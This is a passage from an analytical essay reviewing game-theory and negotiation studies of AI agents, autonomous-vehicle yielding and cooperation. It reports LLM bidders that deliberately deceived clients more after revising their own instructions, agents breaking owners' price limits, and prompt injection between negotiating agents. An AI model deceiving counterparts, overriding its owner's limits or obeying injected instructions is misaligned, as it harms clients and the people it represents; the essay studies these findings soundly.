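|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o, Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Default | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Refine | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |

Without noise, aggression took over less often than expected by chance in every case but one. The exception was ChatGPT-4o's Default strategies with a mostly aggressive start, and the payoffs explain it. With eight aggressive players out of 12, aggressive and cooperative players both average about 1.94 points a round, so neither type has an advantage. With more aggressive players at the start, the cooperative ones would have scored less than the aggressive ones.

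Noise usually helped aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because a player can't tell whether a defection was an accident or an attempt to exploit them. They also warn that self-criticism makes aggressive strategies more viable. The evidence for this is mixed, since the Refine prompt reduced takeovers by ChatGPT-4o's strategies from 66% to 49% in the mostly aggressive population. Refined aggressive strategies earned more mainly because they cooperated more, so calling them dangerous seems a bit too strong.

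These are old models playing a textbook game, and Willis and colleagues noticed that the models identified the game even when it was disguised. A model trained on text about tit-for-tat may write a sensible strategy for this game and still concede too much when it negotiates a lease.

Retaliation also deters less near the end of a game. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes research in which Gemini models almost always mentioned the number of remaining rounds when explaining their choices, and became more selfish when few were left. OpenAI's models were much less likely to defect near the end, and more likely to cooperate again after a successful betrayal. If the last round is known in advance, a partner can safely exploit such a trusting model, though only for a round or two.

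### Bidders that learned to deceive

Tit-for-tat works only if the victim notices the offence. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the victim couldn't. Two agents bid for a contract, and each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. A client agent chose between them by reading only their public statements. Afterwards, an auditor agent that could see everything counted the false claims. GPT-4o acted as both client and auditor.

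The bidders ran on six models and competed in 50 scenarios. After a session, each bidder reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions once. The table shows the results for bidders that had no instructions about deception.

| Model | Contracts won before revision | Contracts won after revision | Turns with deception before revision | Turns with deception after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
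| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

Every model won more contracts and deceived more often after a single revision. Most of this deception seems deliberate. The researchers sorted the agents' reflections by intention and found that Gemini had explicitly chosen to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%.

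It's less clear that the extra deception won the contracts, because a bidder that studies a lost session may also learn to write a clearer proposal. Before revision, explicit permission to deceive raised GPT-5's share of deceptive turns from 64% to 78%, but its share of contracts rose only from 6% to 8%. When Kimi and Qwen bid against each other over several rounds, the reported win rate was 80% without permission to deceive and 66% with it.

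Ying and colleagues also steered some revisions towards honesty and others towards deception. Bidders steered towards honesty could win, and Gemini won every contract. But these bidders still deceived in about 40% of turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for bidders that revised without guidance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a truthful bidder would fare, or how much it would lose to a liar.

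The deceptive bidders did adapt better to new work. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Qwen's deceptive strategy won every time, while its "honest" one won 67% of the time. A false claim to have done similar projects works in almost any industry, whereas a truthful bid has to rely on strengths the bidder really has.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly everybody uses it. One round of revision can't establish that, because it shows only which way agents moved and not where a market would settle. In a real market, a deceived client may leave a bad review, demand a refund or hire someone else next time, and the researchers acknowledge that their simulation may miss the long-term effects of reputation. Their result is most relevant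 to one-off contracts where the client can't judge the quality of the work even afterwards.

### Sharing a road

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, bargain over how to divide the width of a road. Because both sides used the same model, neither could win through greater ability. One copy represented all the AVs and the other all the human-driven vehicles. The researchers instructed aggressive agents to get as much road as possible for their own side at the other's expense, and fair agents to seek a division that was fair to both.

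In each round, one agent publicly claimed a share of the road, and the other replied with its own claim. If the claims added up to no more than the whole road, each side got what it had claimed. Otherwise they tried again, for up to five rounds, and the value of any share fell by 10% with each extra round. If they never agreed, they divided the road in proportion to each side's traffic.

Each row of the table covers 135 negotiations, three for each of 45 traffic mixes. In one version, the agents also received facts about traffic, including that human drivers need larger gaps than AVs.

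| Temperaments | Agreement, with traffic facts | Agreement, without them | Average rounds, with traffic facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aggressive | 31.85% | 29.63% | 3.77 |
| Only the human side fair | 54.81% | 70.37% | 2.82 |
| Only the AV side fair | 83.70% | 85.93% | 1.77 |
| Both fair | 99.26% | nearly all | 1.10 |

Fairness on even one side made agreement much more likely, almost entirely by changing the opening claims. The averages imply that the 43 deals between aggressive agents took about 1.1 rounds each, so two aggressive agents that didn't agree in the first round hardly ever agreed later.

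Deadlock leaves both sides worse off, as in the merge, but the loss is smaller. After five rounds, a share of the road is worth only 66% of its original value, so with equal traffic, each side's half is worth 33% of the whole road's original value. A fair agent does better by immediately accepting 40% of the road, which leaves 60% for its aggressive counterpart.

It remains unknown whether the aggressive agents took more than their share from fair ones. Zhou and colleagues report how the road was divided only for deals between two aggressive agents. In those deals, AVs' share of the road was about 5 percentage points larger than their share of traffic when they were in the minority, and about 9 points smaller when they were in the majority. For negotiations with one fair agent, the study gives only the number of agreements and how long they took. The fair agent may have given up much of its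 share to reach an agreement, or it may have claimed its full share while the other side claimed the rest.

An aggressive agent probably did better against a fair agent than against another aggressive one, if only because it lost less to deadlock. The fair agent avoided that loss too, so this alone isn't free-riding. To tell whether the aggressive agent was free-riding, we would need to compare the fair agent's final share with its share of traffic.

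Pairs of fair agents almost always agreed, but in 36 of their 134 deals with traffic facts, they left at least a fifth of the road unclaimed. Only one of the 43 deals between aggressive agents left that much unclaimed. Even so, a first-round deal that leaves a quarter of the road unused is worth more to the two sides together than a deadlock, in which they lose 34%.

A fair AV side also led to more agreement than a fair human side did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the traffic facts gave the human side's agent a reason to insist on its claim, since it kept pointing out that human drivers need larger safety margins. In effect, it treated part of its share as necessary for safety and only the rest as negotiable. Without these facts, agreement with a fair human side rose from about 55% to 70%.

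Some of the remaining gap may come from the wording of the instructions. When the human side was fair, the instructions told the AV agent to maximize its share "even if this harms" human-driven vehicles. When the AV side was fair, they told the human side's agent to maximize its share even if this reduced the AVs' share. The first wording sounds harsher and may have made the AV agent concede less.

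Aggressive agents also hurt themselves through bad judgement. In one negotiation, autonomous vehicles made up seven ninths of the traffic. Over five rounds, their agent lowered its claim from 85% of the road to 65%, while the human side's agent raised its claim from 30% to 50%. The claims added up to 115% in every round. In the last round, the human side's agent had already seen the 65% claim and could have had the other 35% by asking for it, but it demanded 50% and got 22%. A more capable model would probably have taken the 35%, however aggressive its instructions.

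### Restraint or weaker bargaining?

The same question arises on a larger scale in price negotiations. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five models from 2025. This is probably the Yale study described in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), which reports the same number of negotiations and models.

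Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. If the buyer will pay up to $100 and the seller will accept $60, they have a gain of $40 to divide, and a price of $70 gives the buyer three quarters of it. Every model played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. In 400 of these, a deal could benefit both sides. The table covers those 400 and averages over all opponents.

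| Model | Share of the gain as buyer | Share of the gain as seller | Deals closed as buyer | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 77% | 98% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 73% | 97% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 50% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 58% | 94% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 58% | 86% | 95% |

As a seller, o3 opened at three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It got the largest share of the gain and closed the most deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, with the opposite result. When buying from o3, Flash kept only 12% of the gain, while an o3 buyer kept 32%.

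Bergemann and colleagues conclude that accommodating buyers reveal too early how much they are willing to pay, and they warn against "helpful and agreeable" defaults. That is plausible, but their results don't show that restraint caused Flash's poor results as a buyer. All five models received the same basic instructions, so nobody had asked Flash to be generous. If it had been giving up money to reach agreement, it should have closed more deals than the other models, but it closed the fewest. It did about as well as GPT-4.1 as a seller, so its problem seems to have been a lack of skill at buying more than generosity.

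The label "aggressive" doesn't fit o3 perfectly either. As a seller, it opened with a high price but then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, more than any other model. Its success came from combining a high opening price with well-judged concessions.

In the other 200 listings, the sellers' losses had nothing to do with restraint. The seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so both should have walked away. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of cases and Flash in 9.5%, whereas o3 never did so when it sold to itself. Sellers that broke their owner's limit failed at the most basic part of the task, since even a generous seller can stay within that limit.

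Bergemann and colleagues also trained small Qwen3 models to bargain. Training on examples of another model's negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. Further training by trial and error reversed the drop in deals but also erased most of the increase in their share, because the models earned no reward for walking away from a bad offer. A developer who rewards an agent for closing deals can therefore accidentally make it too accommodating.

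*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) also attributes differences in results mainly to capability. In its simulated supply chains, agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, whereas perfectly rational agents would have needed 1.25. After accounting for delay, the agents kept 66% of the possible gain, compared with 96% for the rational ones. Both sides lose when they haggle too long, so the better bargainer isn't necessarily profiting from the other's mistakes.

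Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid only around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. Agents that ignored their instructions were a larger danger. One agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its buyer wanted to spend $500.

### Does it help to tell an agent to be tough?

The cleanest way to separate temperament from capability is to change a model's instructions without changing the model. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) includes a rough comparison of this kind. For a week, 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, while others told theirs to bargain hard and start with very low offers.

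The tough instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or what buyers paid. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but their owners had asked for about $26 more to begin with. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the $6 difference was no longer significant.

The choice of model mattered much more. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than Haiku did, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

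Anthropic assigned the models at random, but the owners chose their own instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may differ from the others in what they sell and how much they want to sell it. With so few participants, a small advantage from aggression could also go unnoticed. These owners were colleagues who would meet at the exchange, and bargaining in other markets can be more ruthless.

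Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, partly addresses the first two objections. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them, and the researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This suggests that an owner who wants better terms should get a better model before trying to make it sound tougher.

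*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger competition, in which people wrote instructions for agents that then held over 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents consistently did better, according to Walsh's summary of the results in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to reach an impasse.

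Losing deals can outweigh the benefit of taking a larger share of each one. In a made-up example, an agent that keeps 60% of the gain but closes only 70% of its deals averages 42% of the possible gain, while one that keeps half and closes 90% averages 45%.

This seems to contradict the Yale results, in which the most aggressive seller also closed the most deals. But o3 backed down after its high opening price, and an agent that opens high and refuses to move will often end up with no deal. A seller can also be warm without giving way, for example by thanking the buyer and asking what they need while still holding out for $70. If friendliness helps an agent close deals without worsening the price it gets, a cautious agent can be friendly to every counterpart and limit only its concessions.

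Walsh also mentions that prompt injection was highly effective. Prompt injection is slipping instructions into a message so that the other agent follows them as if they came from its owner. An agent that follows such instructions has a security flaw, and tougher bargaining wouldn't protect it.

Owners may not notice that their agents are losing. In Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06 on average when Haiku represented them and 4.05 when Opus did, on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. If owners can't tell that an aggressive rival is exploiting their agent, they have no reason to replace it or change its instructions, and the rival can keep profiting for much longer.

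## Must a cautious agent sometimes refuse to yield?

A cautious agent has to withhold some concessions, or others that know its habits can delay it for as long as they like. Some researchers argue that an autonomous vehicle must therefore run a small risk of hitting people who get in its way. That follows only if a crash is the only penalty the vehicle can impose, but it has safer ones available.

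### A vehicle that anyone can stop

*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) credits the term "freezing robot problem" to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause. If everyone knows that a vehicle will stop for them, someone on a busy street will usually make it stop.

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, explained why human drivers mostly avoid this problem. Pedestrians usually wait for cars even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. Human drivers do sometimes fail to yield by accident, and pedestrians' fear of this keeps traffic moving. An autonomous vehicle (AV) doesn't drink and obeys the law, so pedestrians can cross in front of it whenever they like, as long as it has room to brake. Millard-Ball suggested that AVs might also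 cut in front of each other, since the other vehicle would reliably brake.

Millard-Ball also saw an opportunity in this, because slow AVs might lead people to walk or cycle in city centres. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes two other outcomes from his research. Regulators might fence off roads and fine pedestrians, or people might go back to driving themselves because pedestrians still yield to human drivers at crossings.

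*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) quantifies the argument with a model in which a cyclist reaches a zebra crossing as a vehicle approaches, and can tell whether it is an AV. In the equilibrium where the cyclist and a human driver both choose at random, the driver keeps going only 2.7% of the time, yet the cyclist waits 94% of the time. An AV always stops, so the cyclist always rides across. But Michieli and Badia partly assumed this result. Their payoffs rank stopping above driving on for an AV even when the cyclist is waiting, which no passenger would choose.

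### How small a threat can be

Even occasional refusals to yield can remove the advantage of pushing. As in the hawk–dove game, the advantage disappears once the counterpart refuses with a probability above *V*/*C*, where *V* is the value of going first and *C* is the loss from a crash. With *V* = 2, doubling the loss from a crash halves this threshold.

| Loss from a crash (*C*) | Refusals needed | Crashes per 10,000 pushes if the counterpart pushes anyway | Average loss per push, both sides together |
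|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 20 | 2 |
| 20,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 2 |

So when the stakes are higher, a smaller threat is enough. But the last column stays the same, because crashes become worse as they become rarer. The threat is harmless only if it deters everyone. A child who runs into the road, or a blind person who doesn't see the vehicle, bears the risk without any chance to respond to the threat.

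*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle approaching a father and daughter who want to cross. The vehicle gets its best outcome if it keeps its speed and they wait. But if they cross even occasionally, perhaps out of carelessness, this strategy is disastrous, with payoffs of −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family. A vehicle that guards against everything they might do ends up in gridlock.

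The threat must also be credible. A vehicle that waited to decide until another driver had committed to pushing in would always brake. Its maker therefore has to program the refusals in advance, and other road users have to believe it has done so.

### Sequential Chicken

A model in which each side chooses once between pushing and yielding leaves out the approach, when each can watch the other. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) therefore models the encounter as a series of small games, called Sequential Chicken.

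A pedestrian and a vehicle approach a point where their paths cross. The model divides each path into squares and time into turns. Each turn, both simultaneously choose either SLOW, which moves them one square forward, or FAST, which moves them two. They crash if both are at the crossing point or one square short of it at the same time. Neither can steer, signal or stop completely. The model measures every loss in seconds, so the loss from a crash is the time a person would give up to avoid it.

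For example, suppose both are three squares away, giving way means losing a second, and a crash is as bad as losing 100 seconds. The first number in each cell is the vehicle's payoff.

| | Pedestrian goes SLOW | Pedestrian goes FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle goes SLOW** | −100, −100 | −1, 0 |
| **Vehicle goes FAST** | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |

If both go FAST, they are one square away and crash. If both go SLOW, they are two squares away, and every choice from there leads to a crash. They are safe only if they choose differently. In the random equilibrium, each goes SLOW with probability just under one half, so they crash about half the time and the position is worth about −50 seconds to each.

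That value then goes into the game one turn earlier. When both are four squares away, going SLOW together takes them to the position just described, so that cell contains −50 for each. In general, the value of a position with the vehicle *y* squares away and the pedestrian *x* squares away is the equilibrium value of this game:

| | Pedestrian goes SLOW | Pedestrian goes FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle goes SLOW** | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
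| **Vehicle goes FAST** | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

A computer can work backwards from the crossing point in this way to find the best strategy for every position. Far from the crossing, each side has many chances left and rarely yields. As they get closer, the probability of yielding in any one turn rises towards one half. The probability that a player has yielded by a given turn also keeps rising but never quite reaches one. The contest ends once only one side has yielded, and the other side goes first.

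So a small chance of a crash always remains, and this credible threat makes some pedestrians wait. Fox and colleagues derive this result for the case where position is the only signal, and suggest that other forms of signalling and control could reduce the risk.

If a crash would hurt one side more, that side yields more often. Camara and Fox infer that buying a heavy SUV can be rational for someone in a hurry, until others buy heavy vehicles as well. They suggest taxes or other penalties to prevent such an arms race.

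### The first test with a real vehicle

In April 2026, Soni and Fox reported the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real AV, a small vehicle carrying one passenger. Each of 27 volunteers crossed its path 20 times. Whenever the two were on course to collide, the vehicle's software chose full or half speed at random every half second, using the probabilities in the model's best strategy. It counted a crash as equal to losing 100 seconds.

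The recordings contained 572 moments of conflict, and the pedestrian went on to win in 57% of them. This percentage is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each crossing that the pedestrian won, and further away after each loss. This produced many close contests but also pushed the results towards an even split.

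The pedestrians' behavior fitted the model well, except in the last metre before the crossing point. Hardly any had yielded when they were 4 metres away, and nearly all yielded before they reached the crossing point if the vehicle hadn't. Within the last metre, the model predicts they would yield about half the time, but they almost always did. Every volunteer also faced the same software, so the test can't show whether people would have yielded less readily to a vehicle that always stopped.

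The volunteers' behaviour best fit a model in which a crash was only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions on a real road. The low figure probably reflects the safety measures. The researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, a seventh of normal walking speed, and slowed the volunteers by making them put a foot on every tile. The volunteers also knew that the passenger could cut the power at any moment. Three of them forced an emergency stop, and later said they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

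The model also counts a crash whenever both sides are in the squares around the crossing point, even if they don't touch. The 3 seconds may therefore partly measure how much people dislike having a vehicle in their personal space. Camara and Fox report a similar figure from an earlier experiment in which pairs of people walked towards each other. In virtual reality, however, where a car could "hit" them, participants treated a crash as almost infinitely bad.

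This difference affects how often a vehicle would have to threaten. Suppose waiting delays a pedestrian by one second. If a crash is as bad for the pedestrian as losing 3 seconds, stepping out is worse than waiting once the chance of a crash exceeds one in three. That threshold falls to one in a million if a crash is as bad as losing a million seconds. A manufacturer that based the threat on the laboratory figure would endanger people far more than deterrence requires.

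### Should a machine threaten people?

Many people reject even a one-in-a-million threat. In a consultation that began in November 2018, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked whether an automated vehicle should ever "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who didn't move faced some chance of injury. In the full analysis, published by the Scottish Law Commission, about 60 of the 125 people and organisations who responded were strongly against and about 30 were in favour, mostly with conditions. *Automated Vehicles* (2019), the commissions' short summary of the responses, reports that a majority ruled out any chance of injury.

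Opponents worried particularly about deaf and blind people and wheelchair users, who may not notice the vehicle or be able to move away in time. Fox, who also replied to the consultation, compared the threat to nuclear deterrence, where one side must be capable of an attack it will almost never carry out. The driverless-car company Wayve thought edging through would probably be necessary in most city centres.

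Camara and Fox themselves call deliberate crashes an undesirable and unethical solution. They point out that if a programmer chose in advance to let a vehicle kill somebody, a court might treat the death as premeditated. A careless human driver who fails to brake creates the same kind of risk but hasn't planned it. Fox also told the commissions that a car maker with an assertive, masculine brand had shown interest in programming its vehicles to match. A rule that allowed small threats to keep traffic flowing could therefore serve a car maker's marketing.

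The objection is convincing when it comes to injury. Braking for a person in the vehicle's path is part of the safety floor, and the mathematics requires a risk of collision only if the vehicle has no other way to penalize pushing.

### Penalties that injure nobody

**Coming close.** Camara and Fox propose replacing rare crashes with frequent discomfort. Whether this leaves the safety floor intact depends on speed. Camara and Fox, in *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation*, give the distance a vehicle needs to stop as

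*vt* + *v*²/(2*μg*),

where *v* is its speed, *t* its reaction time, *μ* the grip of its tyres and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With a reaction time of half a second and good grip (*μ* = 0.7), a vehicle creeping at 1 metre per second stops within 0.6 metres. That is well inside what psychologists call a person's personal zone, from 0.45 to 1.2 metres. At 5 metres per second, it needs 4.3 metres. So a vehicle can crowd people safely only at a crawl.

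Milder penalties also have to be more frequent to deter pedestrians. If stepping out saves a pedestrian 3 seconds and a close encounter feels as bad as losing 5, the vehicle must come close more than 60% of the time. If the encounter feels no worse than losing 2 seconds, even coming close every time isn't enough. Pedestrians may also get used to close encounters once they learn that the vehicle always stops.

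Camara and Fox mention horns and jets of water as alternatives, though they note that it is unclear whether deliberately inflicting even small harms on the public is legal. A warning sound is easier to defend because it also helps people who haven't seen the vehicle.

A stand-off in which both vehicles brake in time can also deter pushing. The penalty is smaller than for a crash, so the cautious vehicle has to refuse to yield more often, over half the time if the penalty is 4. Each stand-off delays the cautious vehicle and everyone waiting behind it.

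Michieli and Badia also changed the law in their model so that cyclists had to wait for AVs. A fine of 15 reduced the cyclist's payoff for riding out in front of an AV that stops from 20 to 5, while waiting was now worth at least 15. In the only equilibrium, the cyclist waits and the AV drives on, even though the AV would still brake for anyone who rode out. The fine deters the cyclist, so the AV doesn't need to threaten not to stop.

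However, the fine alone wouldn't have been enough. Before the change, waiting while the AV also stopped was worth only 3, which is less than 5, so the result depends on cyclists valuing waiting much more once the law requires it. Without that increase, the fine would have to exceed 17, or 170 if only one offence in ten led to a fine. Such laws also disadvantage people who walk. Rights-of-way managers told the law commissions that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk on the road.

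Two respondents to the law commissions, the law firm Kennedys and the innovation centre Transport Systems Catapult, suggested that AVs' recordings could help to prosecute people who obstruct traffic. This would raise the chance of a fine without endangering anyone, but it would also turn every AV into a surveillance camera. Camara and Fox warn that identifying individual pedestrians raises data-protection problems. It would be fairer if the law also applied to AVs. In December 2025, Bindley reported that Californian police had stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver, although the law was about to change.

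An AV could limit how much it gives way. At a merge, it could let one car in and then keep its normal distance from the vehicle ahead instead of opening another gap. After stopping for a group of pedestrians, it could set off once its path was clear, without waiting for everyone still on the kerb, though it would still have to brake if someone stepped out. Such a limit caps what aggressive road users can gain, but they lose nothing by trying, so it works best alongside another penalty. There is little evidence so far that drivers treat AVs worse than they treat each other in ordinary lane changes, so a limit may often be enough for merging.

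### What carries over to software agents

A software agent usually has less need to gamble. A seller's agent that turns down a low offer injures nobody, so it can refuse every time instead of making a random threat. It can also set a limit in advance, such as a minimum price or a maximum number of concessions per deal. The limit works only if the agent is willing to walk away, and training that rewards closed deals can make it less willing.

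Delay transfers well to other settings, since an agent can let an offer expire or make a pushy counterpart wait. It still hurts both sides, as it did when language models failed to agree on how to share a road. Legal priority has equivalents in contracts, queues and quotas. If a shared computing service gives each agent a fixed allowance, an aggressive agent can't take more by sending requests faster, and the cautious agent doesn't have to make threats.

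Recording a violation is easier for software than for vehicles because the agents' messages are already a written record. Reporting it is useful only if the report reaches somebody who can penalise the agent's owner. Physical closeness has no real equivalent among software agents, and flooding a counterpart with messages to pressure it could disrupt other users of the same system.

Refusals by software can still hurt people. If two hospital agents need the same patient record and one keeps it locked to gain an advantage, the other shouldn't respond by locking the medication list. It can refuse to give up its place in the queue for routine work, but the safety floor includes access that a patient's treatment depends on.

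## Should caution depend on how the counterpart behaves?

An agent's concessions should probably depend on how its counterpart behaves, but its safety floor should not. In most models, an agent that cooperates only with cooperators gives its counterparts a reason to cooperate, while an agent that helps everybody does not. Most of this evidence, however, comes from games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where refusing to cooperate doesn't hurt the refuser. In a game of Chicken such as the merge, an agent that retaliates hurts itself too, and a single misreading can start a long cycle of retaliation.

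### Why mirroring works

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) compares three rules for AI agents. In its game, each member of a group can contribute 1 unit to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by *r* and split equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. With five members and *r* = 3, each unit contributed becomes 3 and returns 0.6 to every member. The contributor therefore loses 0.4, although the group gains 2. In a group of five, a contributor gets the full unit back only if *r* is at least 5.

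Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations, and more successful players left more descendants. They replaced some members of each player's group with agents.

Agents that must always contribute do not change the player's incentives. If two of the other four members always contribute and *r* is 3, the player gets 1.2 from them whether or not it contributes, and each 1 it contributes still returns only 0.6 to it. In the simulations, players began to contribute at the same value of *r* however many of these agents there were.

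Hintze and Adami then let each player decide how often the agents in the group contributed. Players made the agents contribute and kept their own money. The agents paid their own costs, so players lost nothing by making them contribute, just as a driver would lose nothing by programming somebody else's car to give way. Few drivers can do that, so this result mainly applies to agents that a counterpart can manipulate, for example by prompt injection.

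Only agents that mirrored the player made contributing more attractive. To see why, let *k* be the number of other members and *ρ* the share of them that mirror the player. Suppose that *m* of the remaining members contribute. If the player contributes, so do the *ρk* mirroring agents, and the player gets

*r*(1 + *ρk* + *m*)/(*k* + 1) − 1.

If the player doesn't contribute, neither do the mirroring agents, and the player gets

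*rm*/(*k* + 1).

The *m* contributions cancel out when we compare the two, so contributing is at least as good when

*r* ≥ (*k* + 1)/(*ρk* + 1).

Hintze and Adami reach the same formula, although one line of their printed derivation is missing a factor of *r*. For a group of five, *k* is 4.

| Share of the other members that are agents | Return needed if agents always contribute | Return needed if agents mirror the player |
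|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 25% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.67 |
| 75% | 5 | 1.25 |
| 100% | 5 | 1 |

With *r* = 3 and two mirroring agents, a player who pays in 1 triggers two further payments and gets back 1.8.

The model assumes that agents read the player without error, but the result doesn't depend much on this. If each of the two agents did the opposite of the player one time in ten, the return needed would rise only from 1.67 to 1.92.

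A more serious problem is that each agent mirrors a single player, while a real group may contain several people who behave differently. Suppose two agents are in a group with three people, and each agent contributes with a probability equal to the fraction of the people who contribute. One person's decision then changes that probability by only one third, and the return needed is 3. This is still better than the 5 needed without mirroring, but mirroring works best one to one, as in a negotiation.

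### Setting an example

Unconditional help can still encourage cooperation if people imitate it. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models people and AI agents who play a Prisoner's Dilemma once with each partner. A player who cooperates loses *c* and gives the partner *b*. "Samaritan" agents always cooperate. "Discriminatory" agents always know whether a partner is a cooperator or a defector, and they cooperate only with cooperators.

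People in the model sometimes compare themselves with another member of the population and copy that member with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*)),

where *d* is how much more the other's strategy earns. If *β* is near 0, people copy almost regardless of payoffs. If it is large, they copy only strategies that earn more.

Discriminatory agents give *b* to people who cooperate but not to people who defect. A cooperator gives up *c* in every encounter, so if these agents make up a share *α* of the population, cooperators earn more than defectors when *αb* is greater than *c*. If the agents are Samaritans instead, they give *b* to everyone, and cooperators always earn *c* less than defectors.

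But people can learn cooperation from a Samaritan. A defector sees the Samaritan cooperate and may copy it, even though the Samaritan earns less. Discriminatory agents defect against defectors, so a defector only ever sees them defect.

In Booker and colleagues' equations for a very large population, everyone ends up cooperating if Samaritans make up at least 1 − e^(−*βc*) of the population, or if Discriminatory agents make up more than *c*/*b*. (The paper's simplified version of the Samaritan threshold contains an algebra error.) The table uses *b* = 2 and *c* = 1.

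| How strongly payoffs guide imitation (*β*) | Samaritans needed | Discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Smaller shares of Samaritans also help when *β* is 0.1, since 5% would lead half of the people to cooperate. When *β* is 5, even 20% would lead fewer than one person in 500 to cooperate. Booker and colleagues found the same general pattern in simulations where people met only their neighbours on a grid or network.

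So unconditional help is more promising for habits and manners than for markets, where buyers and companies watch results closely. It also depends on people copying AI, and if they never did, Samaritans would achieve nothing in this model. In the earlier laboratory games, many Americans saw a cooperative machine as something to exploit.

The model probably treats Discriminatory agents too unfavorably in one respect, because a driver who has just pushed in can still learn from watching an AV let somebody else merge.

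In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) allowed people to learn from both kinds of agent. They used the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. Proposers offered either 50% or 10%, and receivers either accepted both offers or insisted on 50%. The simulation had 100 people in each role, plus AI agents.

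When people copied almost only the most successful strategies, AI proposers that always offered half had no effect. About 58 AI receivers that rejected anything less than half were enough to make fair offers the norm. About eight Discriminatory proposers, which offered half only to receivers who would insist on it, were also enough.

Song and colleagues call the strict receivers Samaritans because they follow a fixed rule. But an agent that rejects a bad offer is withholding a concession because of what its counterpart did, so its caution is conditional. Both successful interventions were therefore conditional, and only unconditional generosity failed.

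Yet the Discriminatory proposer is a poor example for a cautious agent to follow. It offers 10% to anyone who would accept that and keeps the rest. Receivers learn to insist on fairness because the agent exploits those who don't, as an aggressive agent would.

The number eight also applies only to particular payoffs. Across a wide range of payoffs, numbers of agents and strengths of imitation, fairness became almost universal in about half of the cases with Discriminatory proposers and in 88% of those with fixed-rule agents. The fixed-rule agents had an advantage in this comparison because their simulations included up to 200 of them, while the others included at most 100 Discriminatory proposers.

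### Reciprocity among language models

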